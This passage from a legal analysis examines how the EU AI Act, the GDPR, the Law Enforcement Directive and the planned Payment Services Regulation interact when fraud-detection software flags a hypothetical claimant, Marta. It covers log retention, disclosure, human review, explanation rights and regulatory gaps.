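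None of Marta's three flags comes from a regulated product, but the Commission's power to switch off duties could apply to software that flags tumours. That power covers the provider's duties on logging and human oversight, but not the hospital's duties as a deployer. The Commission should therefore check whether medical device law contains an equivalent of each duty, including the one on automation bias, before switching it off.

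### Keeping logs or deleting personal data

Three months after the agency clears Marta, she asks it to erase the record that its software flagged her. The AI Act requires the agency to keep the logs for at least six months, but the GDPR gives people a right to erasure when an organisation no longer needs their data. *EU Digital Laws*, a chart from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that personal data in AI Act logs can complicate people's rights to access, correct and erase their data and to object to its use.

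The GDPR does not require erasure if the organisation has a legal obligation to keep the data, while the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Read literally, each rule depends on the other. The sensible solution is to treat the six months as a legal obligation, because the minimum would be worthless if any claimant could cancel it by requesting erasure. Marta's request would then fail for now, and after six months the agency would need another reason to keep the log, such as a pending appeal. Data protection law still limits what the log contains, so the agency could log a case number and store her name separately.

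Marta might do better to ask for a note in the log that a case handler cleared her. The log is accurate, since the software did flag her, but the GDPR lets people have incomplete data completed. The bank has no AI Act logs, but if it assessed her for money laundering, it must by law keep that assessment for five years after she leaves, so it could refuse to erase it. The police can restrict the use of her data instead of erasing it if they need it as evidence.

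The conflict is harder to avoid in tests for bias. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets organisations use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not earlier. An auditor a year later can therefore read the organisation's reasons for using the data but can't repeat the test on the same data. Organisations should at least keep anonymous totals, such as the number of false positives in each group.

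### Telling people about a flag or keeping it secret

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the agency to inform Marta that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her, but not to notify her each time the system flags her. A clear paragraph on the claim form would probably be enough, and it would not warn a real fraudster that an investigation had begun.

For the police, the AI Act refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which requires them to publish general information about how they use personal data. National law can let them delay or withhold details that would harm an investigation. If the police refuse to show Marta her data, she can ask the data protection authority to check it for her. The authority may only be able to tell her that it has done so and that she can go to court.

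Banks face a more direct conflict under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. According to recitals in the April compromise text (Council of the European Union, 2026), a bank that suspects fraud should contact the payer and explain enough for them to understand the risk, making all reasonable efforts to do so before it credits the money. But the bank must never disclose that it has assessed the payment for a possible money-laundering report.

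The two duties will often apply to the same payment. Fraud is a crime whose proceeds criminals launder, so another recital applies the money-laundering rules on reporting and stopping transactions to suspected payment fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat money laundering as unrelated to financial fraud. The disagreement affects what the bank can tell its customer, but not the detector's AI Act status, because detecting fraud and detecting money laundering are both normally outside the high-risk category.

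The compromise is to discuss the payment without mentioning the report. The bank can ask Marta whether she made a purchase and warn her that the seller looks like a scammer. This works well when she is the likely victim. If the bank suspects her instead, perhaps because dozens of hotel guests have sent her tips, it may close her account with only a vague explanation. She then can't respond to the suspicion because she doesn't know what it is, even though one question about her job could have cleared her.

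### Human review of payments that clear in seconds

An instant euro transfer must reach the recipient within ten seconds. A five-minute review by an analyst would take thirty times as long. Card payments leave little more time, since the customer is waiting at the till. But GDPR Article 22 still restricts decisions made by software alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

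The bank can usually let software decline a single payment and have an analyst decide later whether to close the account. The benefits agency has more time, so it can have somebody read the file before it stops a payment due next week.

The Payment Services Regulation will put more pressure on banks to act quickly. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says the regulation strengthens transaction monitoring, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected that banks would have to comply in the first half of 2028. The payment software company Finologee describes monitoring under the regulation as "a direct liability trigger". That liability would give an unsure bank a financial reason to refuse a payment.

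The regulation also limits refusals. The compromise text from the Council of the European Union requires objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and a mismatch between the recipient's name and account is not enough by itself. According to Finologee, the recipient's bank also cannot assume that a payment is fraudulent merely because it is unusual. An anomaly detector only detects unusual activity, so the bank would need other evidence, such as an earlier complaint about the recipient.

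The duty to contact the payer can provide that extra information, and it effectively makes the payer the reviewer. Marta can confirm a purchase on her phone in a few seconds, faster than any analyst could. But this check works better against stolen cards than against scams, because a customer who believes that a scam caller is from her bank's security team will confirm the payment.

### When a human reviewer changes one law but not the other

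If a case handler takes a meaningful part in the decision on Marta's claim, GDPR Article 22 no longer applies, but the detector is still high-risk under the AI Act.

The two laws don't contradict each other, since one concerns how the organisation reached a decision and the other what the system is for. But together they determine whether Marta can get an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide that right:

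| User | Software decides alone | A person takes a meaningful part |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Explanation under the GDPR | No specific right to an explanation of the flag |
| Benefits agency | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
| Police | Explanation under Article 86, subject to legal restrictions | The same |

The AI Act gives the agency's claimants a right to an explanation roughly where their GDPR right ends, but the bank's customers have no right that replaces it. Banks could voluntarily give their customers the explanation the GDPR would have required if the software had decided alone, except where secrecy rules prevent it.

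The start date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The 2026 amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an agency can argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

### When provider and deployer each hold part of the log

If the software company hosts the agency's detector, the AI Act requires the company and the agency each to keep their own part of the record. Under the GDPR, the company is normally a processor, so it must handle personal data only on the agency's instructions and delete or return the data when the contract ends.

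If the agency switches to another supplier and tells the company to delete everything at once, the company still has its own duty to keep recent logs. The GDPR lets a processor keep data that EU law requires it to store, so the company should keep the logs until the six months are over and delete the rest. This depends on the same reading of the AI Act as Marta's erasure request, and no court has confirmed that reading.

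There is no similar solution for matching the agency's records with the company's. If Marta appeals after eight months, the agency may still have a note that a case handler upheld the flag, while the company may have already deleted the score and the reasons behind it. The AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers, but not between a provider and a deployer. The GDPR requires a contract between the agency and the company, but that contract is meant to protect the data, not to help reconstruct decisions.

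The agency should therefore use that contract to set one retention period for both halves, give each case a shared reference number, and require a warning before the company deletes anything. The company would also benefit, because it has to monitor how its product performs after sale and cannot tell how many flags were wrong unless the agency reports the outcomes. Police forces may report less, because they don't have to share sensitive operational data when they notify a provider of a problem.

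IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, were drafting joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR and could adopt a final version by the end of the year. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list responsibility along the supply chain, impact assessments, bias detection and AI decision-making among the topics planned for the guidelines.

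### What no regime covers well

Private detection systems can cut people off from important services without being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's draft counts bank accounts and payment services as essential private services, but only to decide which credit checks are high-risk. A fraud detector that closes a customer's account is therefore not high-risk, even though a credit check that denies the customer an account is. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either if an employee takes a meaningful part in the closure. The customer can still rely on general data protection principles such as fairness and accuracy, but these do not include a right to a review by a second person.

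The rules leave a similar gap for health insurers' claims checks. The draft does not classify them as high-risk, although it acknowledges that they might affect how people benefit from their insurance. The Digital Services Act requires an online marketplace that bans a seller for suspected fraud to give reasons and usually to handle a complaint. It places no equivalent duty on a shop that uses software to refuse refunds to customers who seem suspicious, because the shop is not hosting anything for them.

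Flags can also spread between organisations. Under the Council of the European Union's compromise text, online platforms and banks would exchange personal data to identify fraudsters, provided the exchange meets the GDPR's legitimate-interest test. A marketplace's mistaken flag on Marta could therefore reach her bank. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects data to tell everyone who received the data about the correction, but Marta can't have the flag corrected until she finds out about it.

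Some public-sector systems also fall outside the high-risk category. According to the European Commission, tax relief is not a public benefit under Annex III, even if it supports people financially. Software that flags suspicious claims for childcare benefit would be high-risk, but similar software for a childcare tax deduction might not be, even though a family could lose the same amount. The Commission also excludes police number-plate readers, though it acknowledges that later use of their data could reveal where people travel.

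Another gap remains when police attention to Marta never leads to a decision, because she has nothing to contest under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive or Article 86 of the AI Act.

The AI Act also does not require bias testing for systems outside the high-risk category. Article 4a allows the bank to use sensitive data to check whether its detector wrongly flags some ethnic groups more often, but it explicitly creates no obligation to do so. A bank therefore has little reason to test if it suspects the results would be embarrassing.

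The AI Act provides two ways to narrow these gaps. Companies can adopt voluntary codes of conduct that apply some of the high-risk requirements to other systems, and the Commission must evaluate by August 2028 how well these codes work. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III if they fall within one of its eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Under Article 7, it must consider how much people depend on the outcome, how easily the organisation can reverse it, how unequal the parties are and whether existing law offers effective redress.

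Fraud detectors that close bank accounts would be strong candidates for the high-risk list on those criteria, since Marta depends on her account and has little power against the bank. The main argument against adding them is that high-risk duties could slow down systems that protect millions of customers from theft. The Commission could limit that slowdown by listing only systems used to close or block accounts, not those that decline a single payment. Even this narrow addition would probably meet resistance, given the recital against treating fraud detection as high-risk.
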